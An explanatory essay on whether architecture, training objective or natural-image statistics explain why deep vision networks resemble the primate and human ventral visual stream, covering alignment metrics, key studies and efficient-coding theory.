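# Do architecture and training objective explain why deep networks resemble the brain?

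## What it means for a network to resemble the brain

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple processing units. When engineers train such a network on photographs, its internal responses come to resemble activity in the visual cortex of humans and monkeys, even though the training uses no brain data. Researchers disagree about why. Neuroconnectionists, who use artificial neural networks to state and test theories of brain computation, credit constraints that the network and the brain share, above all the wiring plan and the task. Others credit the pictures, because natural images are so strongly structured that many different systems exposed to them may end up encoding much the same things. Sceptics reply that the usual measures of resemblance may be too loose to support either explanation. The evidence has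 been hard to interpret because earlier studies mostly compared ready-made networks that differed in wiring, task and training pictures all at once, as Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*.

"Resemblance" here means a score calculated from recordings of a brain and a network's responses to the same images. This score is called the network's brain alignment.

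### The ventral stream and how researchers record from it

Signals from the eye reach the cortex mainly at V1, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. The ventral stream, which supports object recognition, runs forward from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023) describes how neurons further along this stream respond to larger patches of the visual field and to more complex patterns. A V1 neuron may fire for an edge at one angle in one small spot. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, IT responses distinguish one object from another and tolerate changes in the object's position, size, pose and background.

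People and macaques recognise objects quickly and accurately, even in pictures shown for less than a tenth of a second. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) concluded that a largely one-way cascade ending in IT achieves this, but that its algorithm remained little understood. The chain is a simplification, because other routes bypass V1 and carry signals from the retina to later areas. Celeghin and colleagues cite findings that those areas keep between 20% and 80% of their activity after damage to V1.

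In monkeys, physiologists insert electrodes into the cortex and count the electrical impulses of single neurons or small clusters. This gives precise timing and location, but only for the few cells near the electrodes. With people, researchers mostly work from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. It covers the whole brain, but blood responds slowly, so Raugel and colleagues used the fMRI signal from 5.5 seconds after an image appeared. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that neural currents produce outside the head. It locates activity imprecisely but tracks its timing well. Using MEG, the same team found that the match between network and brain began to rise about 70 milliseconds after the image appeared.

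Many of the experiments in this debate draw on two public collections of such recordings. *A massive 7T fMRI dataset* (Allen, Naselaris and Kay, 2022) presents the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. The experiment was designed to show each picture three times and to show 1,000 of them to all eight people, so that researchers could compare their brains. The team chose the eight from fourteen candidates for the quality of their data, so the recordings are unusually clean but the group is not representative of scanner volunteers in general.

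The THINGS database is organized around objects instead of scenes. It holds 26,107 pictures of 1,854 nameable things, chosen to cover the range of objects systematically, whereas earlier collections often favored certain categories. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, showed 8,740 of these pictures to three people in an fMRI scanner and 22,448 to four others under MEG. Both projects measured a handful of people very thoroughly, so their data are much more informative about each person's brain than about how brains vary across a population.

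### Units, layers, architectures and objectives

A unit is the network's rough counterpart of a neuron. It takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a connection weight, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Units are arranged in layers. In a feedforward network, the first layer receives the image, each later layer receives the output of the layer before it, and the last gives the answer, such as an object's name. Researchers comparing a network with a brain usually use the responses of one layer between the first and the last.

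A network's architecture determines which connections between its units can exist. Some such limit is unavoidable because even a tiny network can be wired in too many ways to consider them all. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) calculate in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that eight units, with every possible connection either on or off, allow more than 18 quintillion wiring patterns. A convolutional network reduces the possibilities by making many units detect the same feature at different places in the image, so a feature learned in one place can be detected everywhere. A transformer, the other common design, divides the image into patches and combines information across all of them.

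A network's weights start out random, and a network in this state is called untrained. Training then changes the weights step by step to improve a single quantity, the training objective. In supervised learning, the objective is typically to give each picture the label a person gave it. Self-supervised learning uses no human labels and derives its objective from the images themselves, for example by rewarding the network for responding similarly to two crops of one photograph. Experimenters can in principle vary the architecture, the objective and the training images separately to test which of them matters for brain alignment.

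### Linear predictivity

The most common measure of resemblance is how well a weighted sum of network units predicts each brain response. The units are combined because researchers don't expect each unit in a layer to match a particular voxel in a scan.

Suppose an experiment uses *n* images, a network layer with *d* units, and *m* recorded brain channels, which may be voxels, electrodes or MEG sensors. Let *X* be the *n* × *d* table of network responses and *Y* the *n* × *m* table of brain responses. The researcher looks for a *d* × *m* table of weights *W* that brings *XW* close to *Y*. The usual method is ridge regression, which Raugel and colleagues use in this form:

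$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\left\{ \|Y-XW\|_2^2+\lambda\|W\|_2^2 \right\}$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A layer often has more units than the experiment has images, so without the penalty, infinitely many sets of weights could fit the data perfectly, including the noise.

A good fit to the images used for fitting proves little, so the score comes from held-out images. Raugel and colleagues divide the images into five parts, fit the weights on four, predict the responses to the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. The score for brain channel *j* is the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded responses:

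$$R^{(j)} = \mathrm{corr}\left(X_{\text{test}}\,\hat{w}^{(j)},\; y^{(j)}_{\text{test}}\right)$$

A correlation of 1 means the prediction rises and falls exactly with the recording, and 0 means no linear relation. The score depends heavily on what the researcher averages over. For a large self-supervised transformer, Raugel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.45 in the best voxel and 0.09 on average across voxels. Some papers report the share of variance explained instead, so scores from different papers are often not directly comparable.

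The procedure also includes choosing a layer. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, a study of macaque recordings, fitted each layer of an object-classifying network to individual electrodes and tested the fits on left-out images. An earlier layer predicted V4 best and a later one predicted IT best, with noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 and 0.88. This rough match between the order of the layers and the order of the brain areas is a large part of why people took the resemblance seriously. Because trying many layers gives a network many chances to score well, careful studies choose the layer on one set of images and report its score on another.

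### Representational similarity analysis

The second standard measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares which pairs of images evoke similar responses in each system, without fitting any weights. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) set out the steps in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. For every pair of images, the researcher correlates the two patterns of response across voxels and subtracts the result from 1. This gives a dissimilarity of 0 for identical patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. These values fill a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with a row and a column for each image. The researcher builds a second matrix from the network's responses and correlates the two matrices entry by entry.

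A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Four images evoke these responses in four voxels and in five network units:

| Image | Four voxels | Five network units |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Cat | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 |
| Bus | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Mug | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 4, 5, 2, 3, 1 |

In the voxels, the dog and cat patterns correlate at 0.8, so their dissimilarity is 0.2. The same calculation for all six pairs gives the entries of both matrices:

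| Pair | Brain dissimilarity | Network dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bus–mug | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cat–mug | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Dog–mug | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Cat–bus | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Dog–bus | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.82. Both systems put the dog near the cat and the bus near the mug, and they disagree most about how dissimilar the cat and the mug are. Comparing only the rank order of the pairs lowers the correlation to 0.71. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because there is no reason to expect dissimilarities in blood-oxygen signals to grow in strict proportion to those in a model. Other studies, including *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), use the Pearson correlation.

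The calculation is the same for a thousand images, which give 499,500 pairs instead of six. RSA also works when the two systems have different numbers of channels, so researchers can use it to compare a monkey with a human. The important difference from linear predictivity is that RSA does not reweight the network's units. If a layer contains the right information mixed with a lot that the brain area ignores, linear predictivity can pick out the useful part by fitting weights, but RSA cannot. One of the sceptics' main questions is whether fitting weights makes linear predictivity too lenient.

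### Principal components

Several experiments in this debate break a network's responses into principal components, which also help explain why the two measures can disagree. The network's response to an image can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis for every unit. Ten thousand images make a cloud of points, which stretches much further in some directions than in others because many units rise and fall together. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud stretches furthest. Each later component is the direction of greatest stretch at right angles to all the earlier ones, down to directions in which the points hardly differ.

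If two units' responses rise and fall together by about the same amount from image to image, their sum captures almost all of the variance and their difference almost none. The sum is then, up to scale, the first principal component, and a researcher could use it in place of the two responses and lose little information. In a real layer, the first few dozen components may carry most of the variance while hundreds of others share the rest. A component is a direction across many units and need not match any feature a person could name. Variance also doesn't determine importance, since a component with little variance may carry the distinction that a brain area depends on.

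RSA scores depend mostly on the large components, because these dominate the distances between images. In ridge regression, the penalty λ multiplies each component's contribution to the prediction by *s*²/(*s*² + λ), where *s*² is the sum of squared responses along that component over the fitting images. With λ at 10, a component with *s*² of 1,000 keeps 99% of its contribution and one with *s*² of 1 keeps 9%. Lowering the penalty restores more of the small component's contribution. So linear predictivity may detect a brain response that follows a small component, given enough images, while RSA misses it almost entirely.

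### The noise ceiling and the comparison with another brain

A voxel's response varies even when a person sees the same picture twice. Part of any recording is noise that no model could predict, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach on a given dataset, and researchers estimate it from repeated showings of the same images. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, Allen and colleagues put it at 36% of the variance for a typical voxel in visual cortex, after averaging three showings. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.60, the square root of 0.36. If a model reaches a correlation of 0.45 in such a voxel, its score is commonly reported as either 75% of the attainable correlation or 56% of the explainable variance.

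The ceiling depends on how many times each image is shown, as well as on the brain. If the noise is independent from one showing to the next, the voxel with a ceiling of 36% for three showings would have a ceiling of about 16% for one showing and 69% for twelve. Hebart and colleagues showed their test images twelve times and found ceilings of up to 80% in early visual cortex.

Another problem with a ceiling based on one person's repeated responses is that, to reach it, a model must predict everything reliable in that person's brain, including quirks that nobody else shares. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that the standard should be another brain. By that standard, a network that predicts a monkey's IT as well as a second monkey's IT does is as good a model of monkey IT as a monkey is. They propose that a model passes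 when its distance from the animals is statistically indistinguishable from the animals' distances from one another, under whatever measure the researcher has chosen.

The comparison is fair only after a correction for noise on both sides, because a network's responses carry no measurement noise and a second animal's do. Feather and colleagues split the repeated showings into two halves. They fit a mapping *M* from animal A to animal B on the first half, written *M*₁ below, and correlate its predictions with B's responses in the second half. They then divide by a term for unreliability:

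$$\frac{\mathrm{corr}(M_1,\,B_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{corr}(M_1,\,M_2)\times \mathrm{corr}(B_1,\,B_2)}}$$

Here *M*₂ is the prediction from the same procedure run on the second half, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the two halves of B's responses, all for held-out images. If the raw correlation were 0.42, the two predictions correlated at 0.81 and B's two halves correlated at 0.49, the corrected value would be 0.42/0.63, or about 0.67. The derivation is heuristic. It assumes fairly reliable responses and holds best when the noise is Gaussian.

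Researchers also have to choose which "other brain" to use as the reference. Höfling and colleagues used fMRI data from ten people who watched short videos. Their lower reference was how well one person's responses predicted another's, and their upper reference was how well the average of the other nine people's responses did, since averaging reduces noise. Under linear predictivity, their best networks matched or beat the brain-to-brain scores in almost every area, but they found no such saturation under RSA.

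Feather and colleagues estimate that, on a widely used set of macaque IT recordings, current models predict neural responses about 90% as well as another animal's brain does. The best models fall far short of this in a frontal area of the monkey brain. The researchers conclude that the familiar object-recognition benchmarks are close to exhausted and that the field needs new ones. However, meeting their pass mark on a small dataset is weak evidence, because a statistical test with only a few animals will often miss a real difference.

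## The neuroconnectionist case: architecture and objective as the explanation

Until 2014, no model came near these scores in IT. Modellers had done better with V1, because they could design edge detectors like its neurons by hand, but they had no comparable starting point for IT. Some researchers fitted deep networks directly to recordings from V4 and IT, but a deep network has far more adjustable weights than any experiment has images, and the fitted networks predicted responses to new images poorly. Others built known facts about the visual system into a network's design. HMAX, the best-known model of this kind, reproduced some general properties of IT neurons, such as their tolerance for changes in an object's size and position, but not the detailed pattern of IT responses across many images.

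Two studies published in 2014 did much better, and neuroconnectionists still build their case on them.

### Selecting networks for object recognition

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, asked whether networks that recognise objects well also resemble IT without being tuned to. They showed two macaques 5,760 computer-generated pictures for a tenth of a second each while recording from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The pictures were of objects from eight categories, including faces, chairs and boats, at widely varying positions, sizes and angles. Each object appeared against a randomly chosen natural scene, so the background gave no clue to what the object was.

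The team then generated almost 6,000 small convolutional networks. Each was defined by 57 settings, including the number of layers (one to three) and the size of the patch that each unit responded to. The connection weights were random, within limits that were also among the settings. For every network, the team measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort the pictures into the eight categories using the network's output. They also measured that output's linear predictivity for each IT site.

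Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, recognition performance and IT prediction correlated at 0.55. Among another 2,043 networks, produced by an automatic search for settings that improved recognition, the correlation was 0.78. The best of these predicted IT as well as the best of the 1,876 networks selected directly for IT prediction, but selecting for IT prediction did not produce equally good recognition. No single setting tracked IT prediction nearly as closely as recognition did.

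Instead of training the weights, the search left them random and selected architectures by how well they recognized objects. The correlation is therefore evidence about architecture and objective together, and it can't show how much each contributes.

Next, the team combined several networks into a larger one with four layers, and selected it for recognition on a separate set of images with different objects, categories and backgrounds. On the original pictures, this model recognised objects as accurately as a classifier using the recorded IT neurons. The V4 recordings and all the older models fell well behind on the hardest pictures. The model's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, about twice as much as the best older model. The layer below it best matched V4, at 51.7%, compared with 34.1% for the best older model. The V4 result is more surprising,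 because the team had not selected the network for anything related to V4, and V4 neurons carry little information about an object's category.

IT neurons partly follow object category, so any model that encodes category should predict them to some extent. To see whether this could explain the network's success, Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the labels. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and it predicted almost nothing in V4. Many networks with the same general architecture but poor recognition also predicted IT badly. The team concluded that producing a population of units like IT requires a hierarchical architecture combined with good recognition performance.

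The control doesn't fully establish that. A list of correct labels doesn't compute labels from images, so it isn't an alternative to the convolutional architecture. The proper comparison would be a network with a quite different design that recognises objects equally well, and there was no obvious candidate in 2014.

### Category labels and the structure of IT

The other founding study, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014), used a different measure and different brains. Human and monkey IT both separate animate from inanimate things and group animal faces with human faces, although these faces differ greatly in shape and colour. The study tested whether a model could reproduce this grouping without learning the categories from labels.

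They used RSA to compare 37 model representations with fMRI recordings from people and earlier recordings of single neurons in two monkeys, all made in response to the same 96 pictures of isolated objects. The models included HMAX, standard feature sets from computer vision, and each layer of a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. None of the other models had learned from more than 884 images, and many had no training at all.

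The score was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It is the share of pairs of dissimilarities that two systems rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.24 means that the systems rank 62% of the pairs in the same order and 38% in opposite orders. The noise ceiling for human IT was between 0.26 and 0.48.

| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
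|---|---|---|
| Best single simpler model (a version of HMAX) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| All 27 simpler models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Deep network, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Deep network, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Deep network, layers reweighted with added category features | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Layer 7, the last before the network's output, came close to the noise ceiling. For the bottom row, the researchers trained three linear classifiers on 884 separate images to distinguish animate from inanimate things, faces from non-faces and bodies from non-bodies. They then fitted one weight for each layer and each classifier, eleven in all, and scored the combination on images left out of the fitting. It scored within the ceiling's range for human IT. The same procedure gave 0.13 for the simpler models, which was worse than combining them with equal weights, so those models seemed to lack the features that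 IT depends on.

Across the simpler models and seven layers of the deep network, similarity to IT correlated with how accurately a classifier could tell animate from inanimate things, at 0.75 for human IT and 0.68 for monkey IT. Yamins and colleagues found the same relationship using linear predictivity, and finding it with RSA as well makes it less likely to be a quirk of one measure.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The deep network differed from the simpler models in its architecture and its labels, and it had learned from more than a thousand times as many images as any of them. Any of these differences could explain its advantage. Later findings also weaken the claim about labels. According to Doerig and colleagues, self-supervised networks now match brain data at least as well as supervised ones.

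Still, both studies found that networks built to recognise objects resembled the brain in ways they had not been designed to. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this "so did not have to be", since one is a computer program and the other is living tissue. Neuroconnectionists infer that something the two share must explain the resemblance.

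### From a method to an explanation

Researchers turned these results into a general method called goal-driven modelling. A modeller chooses an architecture that reflects what is known about the brain's wiring, and a task the animal has to solve. A learning procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs the task well. The modeller then fixes the weights and uses brain data for the first time, to compare the network's layers with areas of the brain.

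This solves the shortage of data that limited earlier models. Even a large recording experiment yields responses to perhaps 10,000 images, but millions of labelled photographs are available. It also accounts for the middle layers of the network, including their match with V4. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so if an early layer discards the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog, no later layer can recover it. Training the output to perform a task therefore constrains every earlier layer. A related idea, the contravariance principle, holds that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways.

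Neuroscientists usually explain V4 by identifying the shapes that its neurons prefer, such as curves at particular angles. The goal-driven account instead holds that V4 neurons have their properties because those properties help IT to recognise objects. In a book chapter, Yamins describes the newer models as products of "task-constrained optimization", in contrast to earlier hand-crafted models. On this account, the optimization explains why a particular unit in the network exists, even if nobody can say in words what it detects.

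Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, extended this reasoning to all of systems neuroscience. They pointed out that the designer of an artificial network specifies only its objective function, learning rule and architecture, not what the individual units will do. ResNet-50, a popular convolutional network, has more than 23 million weights, but a few pages can describe its architecture and training. Richards and colleagues argued that neuroscientists should look for the brain's objective functions, learning rules and architectures instead of cataloguing what every neuron does.

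The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights. It's easiest to see how it relates to the other components by writing the whole process down. Let $f_a(x;w)$ be the output of a network with architecture $a$ and weights $w$ when it receives image $x$. Training tries to make the following quantity small:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(f_a(x;w),\,y_x\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of training images and $\ell$ is the penalty for a poor answer. The target $y_x$ is a human label in supervised learning, and in self-supervised learning it comes from the images themselves. The usual learning rule then repeats a small step many times:

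$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Backpropagation calculates the derivative efficiently, working from the last layer back to the first. The brain probably does not perform this exact calculation, and researchers are still looking for more plausible substitutes. Perhaps for that reason, explanations of brain alignment in vision have relied more on architecture and objective than on the learning rule.

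The formula also includes the training images, $D$. The weights depend on them as much as on the architecture and the penalty, although Richards and colleagues don't name them as one of their three components.

### Asking why a brain feature exists

*Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) applies the same reasoning to particular features of the brain. Neuroscientists have long described what the nervous system does and are getting better at explaining how, but they less often ask why it works one way and not another. Kanwisher and colleagues propose addressing these questions with networks optimised for tasks that people perform. If a network trained for a task develops a feature that the brain also has, the demands of that task become a candidate explanation for the feature. The inference is stronger if networks with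 the same architecture but other objectives don't develop it.

Biologists make a similar argument to explain why sharks and dolphins have similar shapes. The two are only distantly related, but both have to move quickly through water, and few body shapes do that well. With networks, researchers can also rerun the process under a different requirement and see what changes.

Face perception is a good example. Macaques have small regions in IT, called face patches, where most neurons respond much more strongly to faces than to other things. This selectivity alone doesn't explain what the neurons encode about a face, or why. Doerig and colleagues describe a study that compared several kinds of network as models of these neurons. One of them, the β-VAE, learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the picture from the list. Its objective also rewards it for keeping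 the numbers independent of one another, so one number might track the angle of the head and another the length of the hair. Researchers call this disentangling.

The β-VAE predicted the responses of face-patch neurons better than control networks that lacked its disentangling objective. Doerig and colleagues take this to suggest that disentangling is a goal of the face patches' computations. On this view, the neurons have their particular preferences because those preferences separate the ways in which faces vary.

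The argument is incomplete, though, because a comparison can rank only the objectives that somebody has tried, and another might do just as well. A network also can't learn to separate the ways faces vary unless its training pictures include varied faces, so the result depends partly on the pictures.

Researchers have proposed several objectives for the visual system. Doerig and colleagues cite recurrent networks, whose connections can run backwards and sideways as well as forwards. These networks learned to turn a picture into a numerical summary of its caption, and they explained activity in large parts of the visually responsive cortex better than networks trained to name categories. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, a network learned to predict the immediate future of a visual input from its recent past. It developed several types of response found in macaque V1 and V2,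 and a sensitivity to overall motion like that of MT, an area specialised for movement. It also matched recordings from mouse visual cortex more closely than models based on other principles did.

These findings needn't conflict, since different brain areas may serve different purposes. But they challenge the explanation. If networks trained to name objects, rebuild faces, summarise scenes and predict the next moment all come to resemble the visual system, then either the brain pursues all these objectives or the choice of objective matters less than neuroconnectionists suppose. The way to tell is to compare the objectives closely on the same brain area, because one can match the brain better than another even when both do well.

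### The core that experiments don't test

When the favoured objective changes this often, it's fair to ask what would count against the approach. Doerig and colleagues answer with an idea from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who argued that scientists don't test theories one at a time. A theory yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, for example about the measuring equipment. Write $T$ for the theory, $A_1$ to $A_n$ for the other assumptions and $O$ for the predicted observation. If $O$ fails to appear, logic allows only this conclusion:

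$$\big[(T\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)\Rightarrow O\big],\quad \neg O\quad\therefore\quad \neg T\vee\neg A_1\vee\dots\vee\neg A_n$$

At least one item in the set is false, but the result doesn't show which one. When astronomers saw planets depart from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, they kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. They abandoned them only much later, when other discrepancies had accumulated and general relativity offered a more productive starting point.

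Lakatos therefore divided a research programme into a core of background assumptions, which its researchers don't normally question, and a belt of specific hypotheses, which they test and replace. A programme is progressive if it keeps generating new insights and predictions, some of which turn out to be right, and degenerating if it produces no successful predictions and only repeats or patches old ideas.

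Doerig and colleagues identify two core assumptions of neuroconnectionism. The first is that explaining how the brain produces cognition requires models whose computations are complex, repeated in many steps and spread across many units. The second is that artificial neural networks are a highly suitable language for building these models, because they are simple enough to train on demanding tasks and close enough to biology to compare with neurons. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) take the same position in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, calling networks a language for expressing hypotheses, and no single experiment could refute a language.

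Doerig and colleagues judge the programme progressive, and most of their evidence comes from how vision models have changed. HMAX failed to match activity in IT, and convolutional networks trained on large image collections did better. Critics objected that children don't learn from millions of labels, and self-supervised learning then removed the need for them. Feedforward networks couldn't reproduce how brain responses unfold over time, and recurrent networks came closer. Some objections still have no good answer, such as that changing an image in a way people can't see can make a network misidentify it completely. Doerig and colleagues regard such failures as showing what the models lack, not as reasons to abandon them.

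This record is a little less impressive than it sounds. There are so many possible architectures, objectives, data sets and learning rules that a modeller can often find a combination that removes a particular discrepancy. Lakatos placed more value on predictions that nobody had reason to expect, and there is at least one good example. Researchers used networks to design images for particular neurons in the visual system, and these images drove the neurons more strongly than any natural image they tested. This success shows that the networks predict neurons well in unfamiliar conditions, but not which of the constraints they share with the brain is responsible.

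The claim about architecture and objective isn't part of the neuroconnectionist programme's core. If training images turned out to account for most of the resemblance, neuroconnectionists could give up that claim and go on using networks to study the brain. The programme's success is therefore only weak evidence for this explanation, which has to be tested separately.

### What the explanation predicts

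If architecture and training objective each help to explain brain alignment, changing either one while keeping the other and the training images fixed should change how well a network aligns with the brain. Doerig and colleagues insist on comparisons like these. They argue that a single network's score means little because even a network with random weights can predict some neural activity.

Researchers compared feedforward and recurrent networks that differed only in architecture, with the same training images, objective and learning rule. The recurrent networks better matched both how human brain activity changed over time and people's reaction times. In this case, making the architecture more like the brain's wiring improved the match.

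*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* instead compared networks that shared an architecture but had learned different tasks. In most of them, the layer that best matched V4 came after the one that best matched V1, as the areas are ordered in the brain. But both areas matched the same layer in the untrained network and in networks trained to detect edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points. A stack of layers evidently isn't enough to produce the brain's ordering, even after training on some tasks.

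Simply finding a difference is a weak test, however, because almost any change to a network will alter its score a little. For the explanation to be interesting, architecture and objective must have large effects compared with other factors. Making a network's architecture more like the brain's wiring, or its objective more like the tasks an animal faces, should also tend to raise its alignment.

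Early advocates also made the bolder prediction that a network outside the convolutional family would fail to predict neural responses even if it recognised objects very well. The prediction of outright failure now looks wrong, given the scores that Raugel and colleagues obtained with a transformer. But Doerig and colleagues note that newer engineering architectures perform their tasks better than older ones while aligning less well with neural data. So the 2014 finding that better recognition goes with better prediction of IT doesn't extend indefinitely. This is harder to reconcile with the view that the task alone explains the resemblance than with the view that architecture matters too.

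The proponents also consider the training images. Richards and colleagues list three components (architecture, objective and learning rule), and Doerig and colleagues add the data set as a fourth. They say that different data sets can lead to very different networks, and they want researchers to build more naturalistic data sets to learn which features of the data are needed to match the brain.

The brain almost certainly doesn't share detectors across positions as literally as a convolutional network does, because it has no single stored copy of each detector to apply everywhere. The usual defence of convolutional networks as models of the brain is that natural scenes have much the same statistical structure throughout the visual field, so separate patches of cortex that learn from experience would develop similar detectors anyway. If that is right, part of the apparent effect of architecture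 comes from the statistics of natural scenes.

So the disagreement with those who credit natural images is partly about how much each factor matters, since both sides can accept that a network's responses depend on all four components. If the images matter most, alignment should change little when researchers swap one capable architecture or objective for another, and it should fall sharply when they remove the natural images.

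## The natural-image case: from efficient coding to deep networks

The idea that the visible world shapes the visual system is much older than deep networks. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) compared studying the senses to studying a bird's wing without knowing that birds fly. Physiologists knew many facts about the relay stations between the sense organs and the cortex, but had little idea what the relays were for. Barlow discussed three possible purposes. A relay might detect "passwords", stimuli that are especially important to the animal, as certain cells in a frog's eye seem to respond to small moving things the frog might eat. It might be a filter that other parts of the nervous system adjust. Or it might recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information.

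The password idea is close to the modern claim that the task explains what neurons do. The redundancy idea grew into efficient coding theory, which holds that sensory neurons represent the statistics of natural input economically. Barlow thought both could be true.

He took his definition of redundancy from information theory. Suppose that message *m* arrives with probability $P_m$, and that a channel could carry at most $C$ bits in the time one message takes. The average information per message, $H$, and the redundancy, $R$, are

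$$H=-\sum_m P_m\log_2 P_m,\qquad R=1-\frac{H}{C}$$

For example, two nerve fibres that each fire half the time could carry two bits between them at any instant. If they always fire together, only two patterns occur, so the pair carries one bit and half its capacity is redundant.

Whether the fibres fire together depends on what the eye usually sees. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) stress in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* that a code can be optimal for one set of images but not for another. The theory therefore needs a description of natural images.

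### Which regularities of natural images matter

Photographs are predictable. In a 1987 experiment that Simoncelli and Olshausen describe, people guessed the missing pixels of a picture with 16 shades of grey. Each pixel could carry up to 4 bits, but the rate of correct guesses implied that it carried only about 1.4.

Much of this redundancy exists because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. This also shows up in the power spectrum, which measures how an image's contrast is divided between coarse and fine patterns. In natural images, power falls roughly as 1/*f*², where *f* is the fineness of the pattern, so patterns twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. Video has a similar redundancy over time, because each frame resembles the one before.

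A code can remove this kind of redundancy by boosting the weak frequencies until all have equal power, which engineers call whitening. Recordings from the cat's lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1, suggest that its neurons do this. When the cat saw natural films, the neurons' output had roughly equal power at all temporal frequencies. When it saw random flicker, which already has equal power at all frequencies, the output was strongest at high frequencies. As efficient coding predicts, the neurons whiten input with the statistics of natural scenes, but not input in general.

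Correlations between pairs of pixels, however, do not capture edges, which depend on relations among many pixels at once. Random noise with a natural power spectrum contains no edges or contours, while a whitened photograph still shows them clearly. One sign of these relations is that a filter tuned to one orientation gives mostly near-zero responses to a natural image, but gives very large responses much more often than a bell curve with the same variance would predict. This pattern suggests that a few active units out of a large set could describe any one scene, a property called sparseness.

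### Sparse coding and the edge detectors of V1

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether sparseness could explain V1. They treated a small patch of an image, $I(x,y)$, as a sum of small pictures $\phi_i$, which they called basis functions. Each is multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$, the counterpart of a neuron's response. Learning reduces this quantity:

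$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real patch and the patch rebuilt from the code. It is small when the code preserves the information in the image. The second term penalises activity spread across many coefficients. $S$ is a function such as $|x|$ or $\log(1+x^2)$. σ adjusts for the overall scale of the images, and λ sets the weight given to sparseness relative to accuracy.

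For example, suppose $S(x)=|x|$ and σ is 1. Coefficients of 5 and 0 have the same total squared activity, 25, as coefficients of 3 and 4. The penalty is 5 for the first pair and 7 for the second, so it favours putting all the activity in one unit.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the coefficients that minimise $E$ for each patch, keeping the basis functions fixed. It then shifts each basis function slightly towards what the reconstruction missed, in proportion to that function's coefficient. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random functions and trained them on about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. The great majority of the functions became small oriented edges or stripes, each confined to one place and one scale. Simple cells in V1 respond to patterns like these.

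Edge-shaped functions emerge because they can represent edges with fewer coefficients. An edge crosses many pixels, so a code with one function per pixel needs many functions to represent it. A code made of waves that span the whole patch must also combine many of them to produce something sharp in one place. An edge-shaped function can capture most of the edge with one large coefficient, achieving the same accuracy with a smaller penalty. Training favors that smaller penalty, so over hundreds of thousands of patches it gradually turns random functions into edge-shaped ones.

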